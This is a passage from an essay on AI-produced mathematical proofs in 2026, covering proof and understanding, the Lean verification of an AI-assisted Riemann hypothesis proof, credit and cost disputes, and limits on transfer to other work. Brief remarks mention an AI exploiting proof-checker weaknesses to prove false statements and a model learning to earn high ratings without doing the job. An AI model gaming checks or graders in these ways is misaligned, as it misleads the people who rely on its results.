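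De Toffoli and Duede are therefore proposing a new use of the word for a situation that hardly ever arose before, and the magazine's introduction calls their definition "radical new". The proposal may be a good one, but people who asked for 167 years whether anyone could prove the Riemann hypothesis were using the old meaning, and in that sense the answer is now yes.

### Thurston's case for understanding

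Most arguments of this kind go back to the American geometer Bill Thurston, whose remark about understanding was Bessis's starting point. In *On proof and progress in mathematics* (1994), Thurston asks how mathematicians advance human understanding of mathematics. He chooses not to start with how they prove theorems, because that question assumes that progress consists of theorems. People who are new to computers, he writes, might print out the first 10,000 prime numbers and then discover that they really wanted to understand something, not to have the list.

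Thurston's best evidence comes from his own career. As a young man he proved a series of dramatic theorems about foliations, which are ways of dividing a space into layers. He wrote them up in a difficult style that assumed a lot of background. Within a couple of years, mathematicians were advising one another to stay out of the subject because he was "cleaning it out", and graduate students stopped studying it, though he thought plenty of good questions remained. When he later worked on three-dimensional spaces, he put far more effort into explaining himself and sent lecture notes to about 1,200 people.

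What happened in foliations is a close precedent for OpenAI's October release. A single human, Thurston, proved theorems faster than other people could absorb them, and some of those people lost interest and left the field. Nobody concludes from this that Thurston was bad at mathematics or that he hadn't proved his theorems.

*Mathematical Illustration* (2026) points out that people who quote Thurston's essay often leave out why he wrote it. In 1993 Arthur Jaffe and Frank Quinn had criticised mathematicians who announce results without publishing complete proofs, using some of Thurston's work as an example, and he wrote the essay to defend himself. In *Response to comments on "Theoretical mathematics"*, Jaffe and Quinn complained that he had steered the discussion away from reliability and the written record.

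That dispute was about ideas that some experts understood but nobody had fully written down, whereas the AI-written proofs have every step on record but few people understand them. It's hard to say what Thurston would have thought of them. When formal proofs were still out of reach, he called them "mostly irrelevant" for the present, but he also thought formalising mathematics by computer was very worthwhile and would help simplify it.

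### The four-colour theorem

Mathematicians have already faced a proof they couldn't read, that of the four-colour theorem. The theorem states that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring countries never match. Francis Guthrie conjectured it in 1852, and Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken of the University of Illinois proved it in 1976, using more than 1,000 hours of computer time.

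Appel and Haken began by supposing that some maps need five colours, and considered the smallest such map. It can't contain a country with only three neighbours. If it did, one could merge that country into a neighbour, colour the smaller map with four colours, then put the country back and give it a colour its three neighbours don't use. Mathematicians call an arrangement of countries "reducible" if this sort of argument rules it out. Appel and Haken listed nearly 2,000 reducible arrangements and showed that every map must contain at least one reducible arrangement, so no map needs five colours.

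A person can follow that outline in a few minutes, but only the computer worked through the enormous number of colourings needed to confirm that every arrangement on the list is reducible.

In 1979 the philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued, in *The Four-Color Problem and Its Philosophical Significance*, that anyone who accepted the computer-assisted argument for the four-color theorem as a proof had changed the meaning of the word. A mathematician can survey a traditional proof from beginning to end, but a crucial step in this one relied on a computer run. Tymoczko regarded the run as a kind of experiment, which meant that mathematicians now believed a theorem partly on empirical evidence. The philosopher Paul Teller replied in 1980 that people need to survey a proof to check it, but that whether they can survey it has no bearing on whether it is a proof. His reply applies equally to De Toffoli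 and Duede's definition.

Many mathematicians had the simpler complaint that the proof hadn't taught them anything. Paul Halmos objected in 1990 that it relied on an oracle. Thurston, who still called it a proof, thought the controversy arose because people wanted to understand the proof as well as know the result, and that it had little to do with doubts about whether the theorem was true.

Some people doubted the proof because the parts Appel and Haken had done by hand contained errors, which they later corrected. In the 1990s Neil Robertson, Daniel Sanders, Paul Seymour and Robin Thomas gave up on reading the original and produced a simpler proof with 633 arrangements, again by computer. In 2005 Georges Gonthier announced a formal proof in Coq, an older relative of Lean, and after that little doubt remained.

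Mathematicians came to accept Appel and Haken's 1976 computer-assisted proof of the four colour theorem, but many still wanted a better one. Almost thirty years later, nobody had found a proof short enough to check by hand, which is a reason to doubt that understanding always follows a correct proof.

The four-colour theorem was still useful. In 1993 Robertson, Seymour and Thomas used it to prove a case of Hadwiger's conjecture, a much broader statement about colouring networks, and they didn't need to know why the theorem was true. The Riemann proof has similar consequences. For example, Gary Miller's 1976 test for prime numbers was guaranteed to be fast and accurate only if the hypothesis held for Dirichlet L-functions, which it does. If being able to prove more theorems counts as progress, then a proof that nobody understands can contribute to it.

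### What mathematicians have said together

The Leiden Declaration (2026) is the statement with the widest support. Sixteen researchers drafted it after a conference in the Netherlands and released it on 2 June. Gizmodo counted more than 130 signatories that day, and by 24 November there were 4,445. The International Mathematical Union endorsed the declaration, and The Next Web's *The world’s mathematicians just issued a formal declaration* names Fields medallist Peter Scholze among those who signed.

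The drafters value proofs for their certainty and for "imparting understanding of why their conclusions are true". They suggest that professional bodies might require human descriptions of the central arguments in automated work. Harris (2026), one of the drafters, wrote separately in *Protecting the Values of Mathematics as It Adapts to AI* that the primary goal of mathematics is to expand human understanding. Justin Troyka of California State University, Los Angeles, went further in a comment beside his name on the Leiden Declaration: "A mathematical proof is not valid until it is understood by humans".

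The 4,445 people do not necessarily all share Troyka's view. Much of the Declaration concerns credit, copyright, military uses of AI and the independence of universities. Its advice to governments also includes a section headed "Don't believe the hype", about companies that overstate what their products can do, so part of the Declaration is scepticism about what AI can do. The drafters were describing AI as of May 2026, before almost all of the year's famous proofs. In August the executive committee of the European Mathematical Society noted a wide range of views about the Declaration, including among its own members (EMS's *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026)).

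The Association for Human Mathematics (2026), which announced its launch in September, is more confrontational. Members promise not to work for AI companies or publish AI-written text. They can also promise not to use AI for research at all. By 21 October, 654 of its 1,008 members had made this optional promise, according to Actu Alt Plus' *Pourquoi 1 008 mathématiciens refusent l’IA d’OpenAI* (2026).

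The group responded the day after OpenAI's October release, in a text now in the Association for Human Mathematics' *Statements* (2026). It wrote, "We reject OpenAI's assertion that this release advances our subject". It called the publication of more than 700 files at once "a demonstration of power" rather than of scholarship, and urged a return to science that puts human understanding at its centre. It also complained that mathematicians hadn't asked for the work.

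That complaint is only partly right. Publishing a conjecture invites other people to settle it, though perhaps not one company to settle hundreds in a day. The claim that the release doesn't advance the subject is harder to defend, because the release contained answers to questions that specialists had worked on for years, and some of those answers will support further theorems, as the four-colour theorem did.

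Tao's more specific objection implies that a correct proof can leave the field worse off. In *Math 2.0*, the summary of a public lecture, Tao (2026) criticises the "excessive emphasis on automated solving of open problems by AI" and hopes that AI will be used to sustain the mathematical community instead. Willison (2026) quotes his worry that people are mining good open problems "in a non-renewable fashion". Working on a good problem trains students and leads researchers to invent new tools, and this stops once a machine has solved the problem. If rumours of someone's work can set off a huge AI effort to finish it first, mathematicians may also stop sharing promising ideas.

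Tao's blog also carried a more hopeful essay, *We're gonna need a lot more mathematicians*, by Amit Sahai, a computer scientist at UCLA. Sahai (2026) writes that AI systems are "already producing beautiful new ideas", so the world needs more people who can understand them. He imagines an AI that designs a one-terawatt fusion power plant, which would supply over a quarter of the world's average electricity production, using principles that no human had conceived of. The AI might prove a theorem that the plant is safe. But a theorem only applies to a mathematical model, and somebody has to judge whether the model matches the real plant.

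This is the best practical reason to care about understanding, because it doesn't depend on whether anyone enjoys mathematics. Sahai concedes that people could leave that judgement to AI as well. He thinks they would then base enormous decisions on reasons no human community understands.

### The people who would do the understanding

Sahai's plan depends on young mathematicians, and many of them are thinking of leaving. Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff, three graduate students at MIT, surveyed 268 graduate students and postdocs from nearly 60 institutions for *Early Career Researcher Responses to AI in Math* (October 2026). Romero (2026) reports in *AI Won't Kill Math But Empty Classrooms Will* that about 70% said their chance of staying in academic mathematics had fallen since mid-July, and 9% said it had risen. About 77% felt less motivated to do research, and 76% expected more difficulty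 getting a permanent post. Eighty-six people said they would be "very unhappy" if AI solved a problem they were working on, and six said they would be "very happy".

DeepTech's *青年数学家道心破碎，MIT数学系调研* (2026) reports that, in an MIT mathematics department survey, more than half of those who use AI in their research dislike using it, but over 60% pay for their own subscription. About 17% of all respondents spend $200 a month on the top version of ChatGPT, mostly because they fear falling behind in the race to publish.

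The survey began as a questionnaire for one department and then spread, so worried people may have been more likely to answer it. The question about careers recorded only the direction of change, so someone whose chance of staying fell from 90% to 85% gave the same answer as someone who had decided to quit. On the other hand, nearly all the answers came in before OpenAI's October release and the Riemann proof, which probably didn't reduce anyone's worry.

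None of these questions was about whether a proof that nobody understands counts as progress. If anything, the answers suggest that young mathematicians take AI's abilities very seriously, since few people would reconsider their careers over AI if they thought it was useless. The results do support Thurston's worry about foliations, because if people leave when theorems arrive too fast, fewer will remain to make sense of them.

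### Whether understanding can catch up

Proofs have often become clearer after their discovery. In the Science Friday radio segment *Move over, vibe-coding. Vibe-proving is here for math* (2026), Emily Riehl of Johns Hopkins University said that mathematicians celebrate people for reproving old theorems almost as much as for proving new ones. She expected people to look for another proof if AI found one that was too hard to follow. The Riemann proof has quickly become shorter, which suggests that this has begun, although a shorter proof isn't always clearer.

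AI might also do the explaining. Litt, on the same programme, asked why a system able to prove "an awesome theorem" shouldn't also be able to explain it very well. Riehl partly agreed. She thought an AI that delivers a large and baffling proof "has not finished its job". Windows on Theory's *Math after AI* (2026) warns that anyone who believes AI is inherently incapable of writing exposition or building theories will be disappointed.

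Explaining a proof may be harder than formalising one. *An Alternative Approach to Formal Mathematics that Focuses on Communication and Accessibility* (2026) points out that it is fairly easy to turn a formal proof into English sentences, but the result is just as tedious as the original. A real explanation depends on what its audience already knows and which ideas matter most. Training a system to explain well is also difficult, because no program can score an explanation the way Lean's kernel can check a proof. Developers could test whether readers can then solve related problems, but that takes much longer.

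Some evidence suggests that readers can adapt to AI-written proofs. *AI has its own style in mathematical proving* (2026) describes experiments in which AI tended to rebuild arguments from basic facts where a human author would cite a well-known shortcut. AI was also more likely to depart from the human proof when the statement was harder. This makes the proofs less intuitive, but the pattern is partly predictable, so mathematicians can learn to expect it.

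Even a perfect explanation takes time to absorb. Benjamin Collas, a mathematician at Kyoto University, stresses that each reader has to rebuild the understanding for themselves (Collas 2026, in *Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI*). AI can make that easier, but a person still has to do it, and only a limited number of people can.

### Why this is not capability scepticism

This view is about whether a proof is valuable to mathematicians, not what the proof shows about the system that produced it. People often mistakenly quote it as evidence that AI can't really do mathematics, but a machine that proved the Riemann hypothesis in a form nobody could read would still have proved it.

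Several people who put understanding first also acknowledge that AI can do some of the work of mathematics. Collas calls theorems the "residue" of mathematics and understanding its product, but he also says that language models can now tell good lines of attack from bad ones. He wouldn't bet against their learning to choose their own definitions, and argues that this wouldn't weaken his argument, because somebody would still have to recognise a good choice. In *Mathematics of the Future*, Etingof and Gerovitch (2026) write that AI gained the ability to do mathematical research in 2026, and call the growth in knowledge extremely exciting. They want universities to hire people for their judgement and depth of understanding, and to rely less on lists of papers.

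Sanderson (2026), in *If math is more than proof*, explains that mathematicians rewarded proofs as a proxy for understanding. The proxy worked because a person could hardly find a difficult proof without understanding a great deal, but AI has broken that link. Sanderson, who makes popular videos about mathematics, proposes giving academic credit for "motivated explanations" that help people see why a result is true.

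Some critics mix the two questions. In March, Riehl said that AI hadn't yet come up with new problems or new mathematical worlds to explore, and in August Schneier made a similar point about new theories. Those are claims about capability, which a future system could refute. Tarik Aougab of Haverford College holds in *Navigating the AI crisis* (2026) that mathematics is by definition a human practice, a claim that no system could refute. He argues that if only the supply of true statements mattered, society should divide its mathematics budget among whatever produces them best, whether a person, a computer model or a plank of wood. Someone who agrees with him can believe that AI will prove every theorem mathematicians care about and still think it will never do mathematics.

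## Whether the proofs are right, and how much of them is the AI's work

People arguing about understanding assume that the AI-written proofs are correct. When Levent Alpöge announced on 20 November 2026 that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, it was another day before anyone outside Anthropic could be sure the proof was correct. Some people kept denying it even then. Others accepted the proof but dismissed the achievement, saying that people had done the real work, that a rich company had got the answer by spending heavily on computing power, or that the machines had picked problems that were easier than they looked.

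### The Riemann proof in its first week

Every year, as Maier points out, people announce that they have proved the Riemann hypothesis, and nearly all of them turn out to be mistaken. Alpöge was more credible than most, because he is a serious number theorist and a junior fellow at Harvard who now works at Anthropic. Instead of a paper, he posted a four-page note and an archive of 175,187 Lean files, about 17 million lines. He explained that he had not yet mastered much of the mathematics around his own argument. He also thought it would be inappropriate to post an enormous document that nobody could read, so he released the code instead.

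Andrew Sutherland of MIT compiled it first, followed by Simon DeDeo of Carnegie Mellon University, according to Torres. Others then compiled it with independent versions of Lean, in case the usual one had a bug. This took hours, and at least one person livestreamed the progress bar.

On 21 November the Lean and Mathlib communities declared "full confidence" in the proof and answered Buzzard's four questions in turn. Mathlib already contained a statement of the hypothesis, vetted by experts in Lean and number theory. Dozens of people had compiled the code and obtained the same export file, a bare record of the proof's steps. Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem in Alpöge's library was exactly Mathlib's statement. Several checkers, written by different people in different programming languages, accepted the export. The checkers never ran Alpöge's own files, so malicious code in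 those files could not have influenced the result.

Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, describes a separate check on the University of Waterloo's servers. An independently written kernel checked the 1,484,729 definitions and results that the main theorems depend on and reported no errors. Rubinstein ran the checks with Claude Code, an Anthropic product, which might trouble some readers, but he published his scripts so anyone could repeat them, and other people separately reached the same verdict.

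On the day of Alpöge's announcement, Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted a 940-page draft proof of the same hypothesis by Alessandro Masullo, who had worked without AI. Brian Conrad, another mathematician, had already spent months reading it. Within hours, readers had used AI models to find problems in the argument, and Vakil updated his post to say so, as Torres recounts. Masullo himself says the manuscript is far from ready, according to Mowshowitz. Months of expert reading had not settled whether his proof was right, while volunteers with computers took a day to settle that question for the 17 million lines of Lean.

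The announcement gave a false page count, which no proof checker could have caught. Alpöge wrote in a footnote that he had amused himself and reached more than 250,000 pages, and that Theorem 1 of the resulting "book" began by noting that a number other than 1/2 must be either larger or smaller than 1/2. Dupré (2026) reported the length as fact that same day in *Anthropic Mathematician Claims He's Solved the Riemann Hypothesis Using Claude*, and Marcus cited it when he called the proof "hardly elegant". Three days later Alpöge said on X that the figure had been a joke, according to *数学家Alpöge澄清黎曼猜想证明争议*, a machine-written Chinese news brief from DoNews. He also conceded that the 17 million lines included redundant and poor-quality code.

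On 25 November Luke Sernau, working with Claude and colleagues at Anthropic, posted a rewritten proof of the same theorems in two editions, a readable one of about 300,000 lines and a compact one of about 76,000. A reader who would need 142 years to get through the original would need two and a half years for the readable edition at the same pace. By the next day, Rubinstein had confirmed that the compact edition proves exactly the same statements, and six kernels had accepted it.

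People have also started to write the argument out in ordinary mathematical language. Rubinstein's guide, written with three AI systems, had grown to 265 pages by 22 November. It reduces the hypothesis to thirteen simpler claims but doesn't yet prove any of them outright, so readers still have to rely on the Lean code for those. Early in December, the number theorist Jack Thorne gave a talk on the proof to a packed Cambridge lecture theatre, according to Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, which describes the problem as solved.

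### A refutation with a large audience

On the day of the announcement, a physics graduate student claimed to have found a potentially fatal flaw in the proof. The student persisted after the Lean and Mathlib statement, and on 23 November posted a preprint and claimed that the code "does not prove Riemann". *The Strange, Dark Tale* (Singal, 2026) traces how the claim spread. Four of the accounts that reposted one of the student's messages had between 170,000 and 264,000 followers each. The prediction market Polymarket also mentioned the student's doubts, which Singal thinks may have moved its prices slightly.

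Reposting a message doesn't always mean agreeing with it, and follower counts are a poor measure of how many people read it. Singal is also open about using Claude every day and having little sympathy for people who think AI progress is hype. But his explanation for the claim's popularity is convincing. A botched proof of the most famous problem in mathematics would have been striking evidence that AI companies exaggerate, so people who already believed that had a strong reason to want the refutation to be true.

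Singal reports that Gary Marcus took the student's side and helped spread the claim, but this is hard to reconcile with Marcus's own newsletter post of 22 November. In it, Marcus calls the result amazing, says that Alpöge and Claude worked "to jointly solve RH", and doesn't mention any flaw. His arguments are about human guidance and the special advantages of mathematics, and they would make little sense if the proof had failed.

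Doubt was reasonable on 20 November. Aaronson was betting that the proof would stand, but he wrote that he wasn't completely sure. Lean had accepted a false disproof of the Collatz conjecture four months earlier. He thought a sufficiently motivated AI could almost certainly exploit Lean's weaknesses to prove something false, though he saw no sign that this had happened here.

By 23 November a doubter needed a much more specific objection. To deny that the code proves the Riemann hypothesis, they had to claim that Mathlib states the hypothesis wrongly, that two comparison tools both misread the theorem, or that several kernels all accepted an invalid step. Each would be easy to demonstrate if true. A kernel bug, for example, would let someone write a short proof that 0 equals 1, as Gopinathan did with a similar contradiction in July. Even people who couldn't follow the number theory could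 have asked the student which of the three had gone wrong.

### The Erdős announcement of October 2025

Doubters had a recent reason to distrust announcements by AI companies. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, then a vice president at OpenAI, wrote on X that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved Erdős problems and made progress on eleven others. Thomas Bloom, the mathematician who runs the website that lists these problems, called this "a dramatic misrepresentation". His site marked a problem as open if he personally didn't know of a solution, and GPT-5 had searched the literature and found papers that already contained the answers. Weil deleted the post, and his colleague Sébastien Bubeck, who had also publicised the results, acknowledged that the model had only found existing solutions.

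OpenAI's staff were wrong about the novelty of the solutions in those papers, not about the mathematics. Lean would have accepted a formal version of any correct solution among them, old or new, because its kernel doesn't check whether a theorem has been proved before. Checking novelty requires a person or system that can search the existing literature.

This matters little for the Riemann hypothesis, which every number theorist knew was open, but more for OpenAI's October 2026 release, which covered 372 problems, some so obscure that an old journal could contain a forgotten solution. Doubters could also fairly conclude that employees of AI companies sometimes announce results before asking the obvious expert. They would have been wrong to conclude that AI couldn't solve such problems. Seven months after Weil's post, an OpenAI model produced a new result, a disproof of Erdős's unit distance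 conjecture.

### Which results have failed

OpenAI withdrew three of its 722 manuscripts less than a day after the October 2026 release. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints* (2026) explains that a sign error invalidated the argument in one of them, and the other two relied on that manuscript's construction. People often make sign errors too, and a program that checks every step of a proof would have caught this one.

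When the Riemann proof came out, Aaronson observed that no AI result with a Lean certificate had yet needed to be retracted, while several without one had. The comparison slightly favours the certified results, because authors may choose to formalise the arguments they already trust most. The record is also short. By Buzzard's count, about 250 of OpenAI's October results came with Lean code that did state the paper's main theorem. With no failures in 250 trials, a standard statistical rule gives 95% confidence that the true failure rate is below about 3 in 250, or 1.2%. The main reason to trust certificates much more than this record supports is the way the kernels work.

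A certificate covers only the formal proof, and the written version an AI system publishes may use a different argument. According to Torres's summary, a paper by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen found that the Lean proof of OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result does not correspond to the written one. The Lean proof still establishes the theorem, but a mathematician who studies the 166-page paper is reading an argument that Lean didn't check. This problem did not arise with the Riemann announcement, which had no written proof.

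### How much a motive should count

Many people distrusted the Riemann proof because Anthropic stood to gain from it. That is a fair reason to suspect a proof before anyone has checked it, but it is almost irrelevant afterwards.

Suppose a company believes it has proved a famous conjecture, and an outsider would give such a proof a 10% chance of being right. The company announces every correct proof, but it also announces the 20% of wrong ones whose errors it misses. Out of 1,000 such proofs, it would announce the 100 correct ones and 180 of the 900 wrong ones. An outsider who hears an announcement should therefore give the proof a 36% chance (100/280) of being right.

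Now suppose the company has shares to sell, and this makes it careless enough to announce 40% of its wrong proofs. It will make 360 false announcements for every 100 true ones, so the outsider's belief that an announced proof is right should fall by more than a third, to 22%.

Then independent people run a check that 99% of correct proofs pass, but only 0.1% of wrong ones do. On average, 99 of the 100 correct proofs pass, along with fewer than one of the 180 or 360 wrong ones.

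| Share of wrong proofs the company announces | Belief after the announcement | Belief after the proof passes the check |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 36% | 99.8% |
| 40% | 22% | 99.6% |
| 100% | 10% | 99.1% |

The company in the bottom row announces every proof it has, right or wrong, so its announcement is no evidence that the proof is right. Even so, its proofs are about 99% likely to be right once they pass.

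This only works if the motive can't influence the check. If only the company's own staff had run the check, the outsider would have to ask how honestly they did it. For the Riemann proof, people at several universities ran the programs, and third parties had written some of the checkers. The motive also still matters if the check is weak. If half of all wrong proofs could pass, as might happen when a friendly expert reads a paper in a hurry, the outsider would give the proof a 52% chance of being right without the financial motive and 35% with it. So it is sensible to ask who profits from a proof that exists only as a written paper. Once a proof has passed an independent formal check, a sceptic has to find something wrong with the check.

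The timing of the Riemann announcement doesn't fit the simplest explanation of its motive, that Anthropic wanted to help its share sale. Alpöge wrote that everything had come together late on the Sunday before, and that he then discussed an announcement with Anthropic's leadership. Torres notes that Alpöge also described a "constraint to respect". Anthropic completed the share sale that Wednesday without mentioning the result, although the constraint may have been a legal one that left it no choice.

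### Whether people did the real work

Even after a proof has passed checking, a critic can argue that the AI system deserves little of the credit. The fiercest such dispute was over September's Navier–Stokes proof. On 8 September, hours before OpenAI's announcement, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University released three results he had obtained with Alpöge. They showed that solutions to several equations related to Navier–Stokes can blow up under a smooth outside force. The two also believed they had a similar result for a version of Navier–Stokes with weaker friction, but they held it back because the Lean verification hadn't finished.

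Buckmaster alleged that OpenAI had taken on the problem after learning that he and Alpöge were using a specific method to solve a related one. Scientific American reported that OpenAI denied this. Aaronson declined to judge the whole dispute, but wrote that OpenAI seemed to have stepped in with far greater resources after hearing of their progress, which some people might call "unsportsmanlike". Both sides agreed that their work built on an approach that two human mathematicians, Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, had developed over several years.

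If Buckmaster is right, OpenAI received a very valuable hint. People can waste years on a bad approach to a famous problem, so it helps enormously to hear that a good team is making progress with a particular one. The proof would then be weaker evidence that OpenAI's model can choose a promising approach by itself, but no weaker as evidence that it can carry one through, because nobody had given it the rest of the argument. Buckmaster and Alpöge used language models too, and Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) notes that Lean played a major role in both projects. The two sides disagreed about what one group of AI users owed another, and neither thought the AI had done little.

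The committee of five outside experts that accepted OpenAI's Yang–Mills proof in November made a similar complaint. In *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (November 2026), Douglas, Gross and colleagues reported that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier human work it relied on. That is a serious fault in a scientific paper, and OpenAI should correct it, but the committee didn't think less of the proof because of it.

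Human mathematicians also build on one another's work. Grigori Perelman proved the Poincaré conjecture, the first Millennium Problem to be solved, by completing a programme that Richard Hamilton had begun two decades earlier. In 2010 Perelman turned down the million-dollar prize, partly because he thought Hamilton had contributed as much as he had. People who argue that Hamilton deserved more of the credit don't conclude that Perelman was a mediocre mathematician. We should apply the same standard to an AI system that completes a human programme.

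The amount of human help during the work varied much more than either enthusiasts or critics usually admit:

| Result | What people contributed | What the AI contributed |
|---|---|---|
| Share of zeta zeros on the line (August) | A request from a non-mathematician, published papers to build on, and a review by two number theorists | A new goal, the combination of earlier results, and a draft paper |
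| Navier–Stokes with a force (September) | The general approach and the choice of problem | A 166-page paper and a Lean proof |
| OpenAI's mass release (October) | For most results, a single prompt | The proofs |
| Riemann hypothesis (November) | Months of expert guidance and the overall direction | Much of the decisive argument |

Anthropic reports that in the August case, Claude offered to write up its findings and recommended that a human number theorist check them. Alpöge and his colleague Ralph Furman then studied the work to understand it, while Claude and another employee translated it into Lean.

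The Riemann proof needed much more from a person. The AI researcher Christian Szegedy, whom Marcus quotes, said that Alpöge "made all the right (life) choices at the right time". Alpöge says he had been combining two very different ideas in a simplified "toy" problem, and that he guided Claude to the right version of the real one. After that, he says, Claude got far ahead of him. The argument depends heavily on a branch of number theory that he admits he has little mastery of, so he probably couldn't have finished it alone either.

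Marcus concludes that current AI couldn't have proved the hypothesis without such a partner. The August attempt supports him somewhat, because a request for the whole hypothesis produced only a partial result. But Anthropic's models may have improved in the three months between the two attempts, and Alpöge could build on an OpenAI result from October that nobody had in August. A fair test would be to give the same model to several people of different ability and see how far each got.

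OpenAI's October results are harder to credit to human guidance, since most of them came from a single prompt. In *Brief remark on OpenAI’s giant math drop*, Marcus (2026) complained that OpenAI described its procedure too vaguely for outsiders to tell how the proofs had come about. He wanted to know, for instance, whether the model had produced them in one go or had gone back and forth with Lean, a proof checker. The answer matters for predicting what the same model can do elsewhere, but the proofs would be the system's own work either way.

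### Whether a company simply bought the answer

Aaronson puts the computing cost of OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof at $15 million or more. The run used 10,000 agents over 88 hours, or 880,000 agent-hours if every agent worked the whole time. On that assumption, each agent-hour cost about $17, which is cheap for research mathematics, and the total was large because the run used so many of them.

In 2020, nobody could have produced a proof of this kind with $15 million of computing, however cleverly they spent it. The improvement since then, which the critics who credit the budget leave out, is what people mean when they say that AI has become more capable. The same sum would pay for about 100 years of a postdoctoral researcher's time, at $150,000 a year including overheads. Mathematicians have probably spent more time than that on Navier–Stokes since the Clay Mathematics Institute offered its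 prize in 2000.

The cost matters for other reasons. A university department can't spend $15 million on one problem, so academics making steady progress may be beaten to a proof without knowing they had a competitor. The cost also limits what an investor can learn from the proof. The prize for the problem is $1 million, which OpenAI says it doesn't want, and the computing alone cost at least fifteen times as much. Nobody would pay for AI to do an ordinary office task if it needed anything like that much computing.

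### Whether AI picks easy problems

The worry that companies announce only the problems that suited their systems still applies to OpenAI's October release. Human mathematicians also choose problems they think they can solve, but they can't try thousands at once. So a long list of solved problems doesn't show how an AI system would do on a problem somebody else picked.

A better test starts with a list of problems chosen without regard to what AI has solved. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (December 2026), the LessWrong contributor djbinder ranked open problems by how often papers mention them. Of the 100 most-discussed problems, 32 had been resolved in the previous six months. That is more than mathematicians had resolved from 1992 to 2025, and the previous record for a whole year was four. If AI could only solve neglected problems, very few of the 32 would have been resolved.

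A well-known problem isn't necessarily a hard one. Papers may mention a conjecture often because many other results would follow from it, and one proof can settle several related conjectures at once. The other 68 problems may also include the hardest ones, such as P versus NP. So AI has probably solved the easier problems on the list first, as mathematicians would have done, but these include some that specialists had failed to solve for decades. If the only evidence that a problem was easy is that an AI system solved it, no result could disprove the claim that AI solves only easy problems, and the claim doesn't help predict whether AI can solve the next one.

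A related dismissal is that AI only finds counterexamples. There is some sense in this, because proving a conjecture usually means dealing with infinitely many cases, while a single counterexample refutes it. A machine can also test candidates without tiring, and it has no reputation to lose by attacking a claim that most experts believe. Two of the first famous results of 2026 fitted the pattern. OpenAI's model disproved the unit distance conjecture in May, and in July Alpöge used Claude to find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, work covered in Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea*.

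Finding a counterexample can be very hard even when checking it is easy. In 87 years, no mathematician found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture.

In any case, the pattern didn't last. The proofs of the Riemann hypothesis, Yang–Mills existence and VP ≠ VNP are not counterexamples. Among the 300 most-discussed problems, djbinder found that counterexamples made up a fifth of AI's results by December, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade. A critic who had seen only the results up to July could reasonably have suspected that AI was better at refuting conjectures than at proving them.

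## Whether success in mathematics carries over to paid work

An AI system could help prove the Riemann hypothesis and still be bad at most paid work. A program can check a formal proof automatically. Developers use such checks to train their models as well as to grade them, which is a reason to expect AI to be better at mathematics than at most other work.

### Training on checkable tasks

A language model starts by learning to predict text that people have written. Developers then use reinforcement learning to strengthen whatever works. For a theorem in Lean, one common version goes roughly like this:

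1. The model writes, say, 16 separate attempts at a proof. It picks its words partly at random, so the attempts differ.
2. Lean checks them, and each attempt scores 1 if it passes and 0 if it fails.
3. The training software compares each score with the average for that theorem. If four attempts passed, the average is 0.25, so each passing attempt gets +0.75 and each failing one gets −0.25.
4. The software adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the choices in the passing attempts more likely and those in the failing attempts less likely.
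5. The model moves on to another theorem, and the cycle repeats an enormous number of times.

If all 16 attempts at a problem fail, every score equals the average and the model learns nothing. Developers therefore need problems the model can solve some of the time, and mathematics has an endless supply of them at every level of difficulty.

A reliable check is just as useful after training. Suppose a model solves a hard problem in only 1% of its attempts. If the attempts are independent, there is a 99.3% chance that at least one of 500 will succeed, and Lean will identify it. Without a check, the user would have 500 answers, about five of them right, and no way to tell which. A careless reviewer who accepted every right answer and 10% of the wrong ones would pass about 55 answers, about 50 of them wrong.

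Most paid work lacks some or all of what makes this possible:

- Success is often a matter of opinion. A client can reject a logo that meets every point in the brief.
- The result may take months to appear, and then depend on much else. A sales plan can fail because a competitor cut its prices.
- Failed attempts do harm. An accountant can't file 500 versions of a tax return and keep the one the tax office accepts.
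- The instructions are incomplete, because an employee is supposed to know about last year's argument with the supplier.
- Some work needs a physical trial, which no amount of computing can speed up very much.

Developers can still train models on such work by having people rate the results or having another model grade them against written criteria. Those ratings cost more or contain more errors, and a model can learn to get high ratings without doing the job. Some skills from mathematics may also transfer, such as noticing a mistake or trying another approach after a failure.

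*Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) offers some evidence that progress has been broad. The researchers collected over 60,000 evaluations from experienced workers, covering more than 6,000 tasks from the American government's catalogue of occupations. AI had mostly improved steadily across many tasks at once, with little sign of sudden jumps in a few narrow ones. That counts against the idea that only mathematics and programming have benefited. But the researchers chose tasks that a language model could plausibly handle in text, which leaves out much of what people do at work.

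### Physics and laboratory science

Science lies between mathematics and ordinary work because experiments give answers, but slowly. Defector's December essay on AI and mathematics proposes a scale from deductive fields, where reasoning alone can settle a question, to inductive ones, where researchers have to observe the world. OpenAI's Yang–Mills proof belongs at the deductive end because it needed no new experiment.

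The same essay mentions an OpenAI researcher who used 400 million tokens, the short pieces of text that models read and write, without getting a realistic quantum theory of gravity. Physicists have failed at the same problem for most of a century, so this is little evidence of a weakness in AI. But even a promising theory would still need to be tested, and experiments that could test quantum gravity are extremely hard to build.

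The developers of DeepMind's AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. They trained it on more than 100,000 structures that biologists had measured over decades, so every prediction in training had a known answer. Drug developers have no such answers for a new drug. They have to give it to patients and wait, and roughly nine in ten drugs that enter human trials fail. A model that generates ten times as many good candidates won't lead to ten times as many medicines unless someone also runs more trials.

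Automated experiments also need a good check on their results. In 2023 researchers at Berkeley reported that their A-Lab, a robotic laboratory guided by AI, had made 41 new materials in 17 days. The chemists Robert Palgrave and Leslie Schoop went through the data with colleagues and concluded that it had made no new materials. The robots had mixed and heated the powders as instructed, but the lab's software had misread X-ray measurements, and many of the supposed discoveries were probably known compounds.

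### How long a task AI can finish

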